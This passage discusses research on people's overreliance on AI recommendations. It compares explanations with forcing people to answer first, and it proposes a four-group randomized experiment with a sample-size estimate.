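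The most useful reply is in a comment under the post, apparently Hullman's own follow-up. The effect of a simple interruption is an estimate of how much attention alone can achieve, so researchers can use it as a baseline for more elaborate ideas, such as a new kind of explanation. If the explanation helps no more than asking people to stop and think, its content may not matter.

The meal experiment provides only part of that baseline, because it tested making people think first when they had explanations, but not when they had only suggestions. The experiments on partial explanations give a hint about the missing part, because full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones did, even though they left no gap to make people think. The content of the explanations therefore seems to have mattered on those tasks.

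A better test would randomly assign people to see a recommendation with or without an explanation, and either immediately or after giving their own answer. If answering first reduced overreliance equally with and without explanations, and explanations had no effect of their own, the benefit would come from attention. If explanations increased overreliance only when people saw the advice immediately, careless reading would be a likely cause of the pattern Bansal and colleagues reported.

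The test would also need to measure how often people accepted correct advice, to distinguish better judgement from general scepticism. Under the earlier assumptions, it would need about 200 people in each of the four groups to detect a 10-point difference between the effects of forcing with and without explanations.
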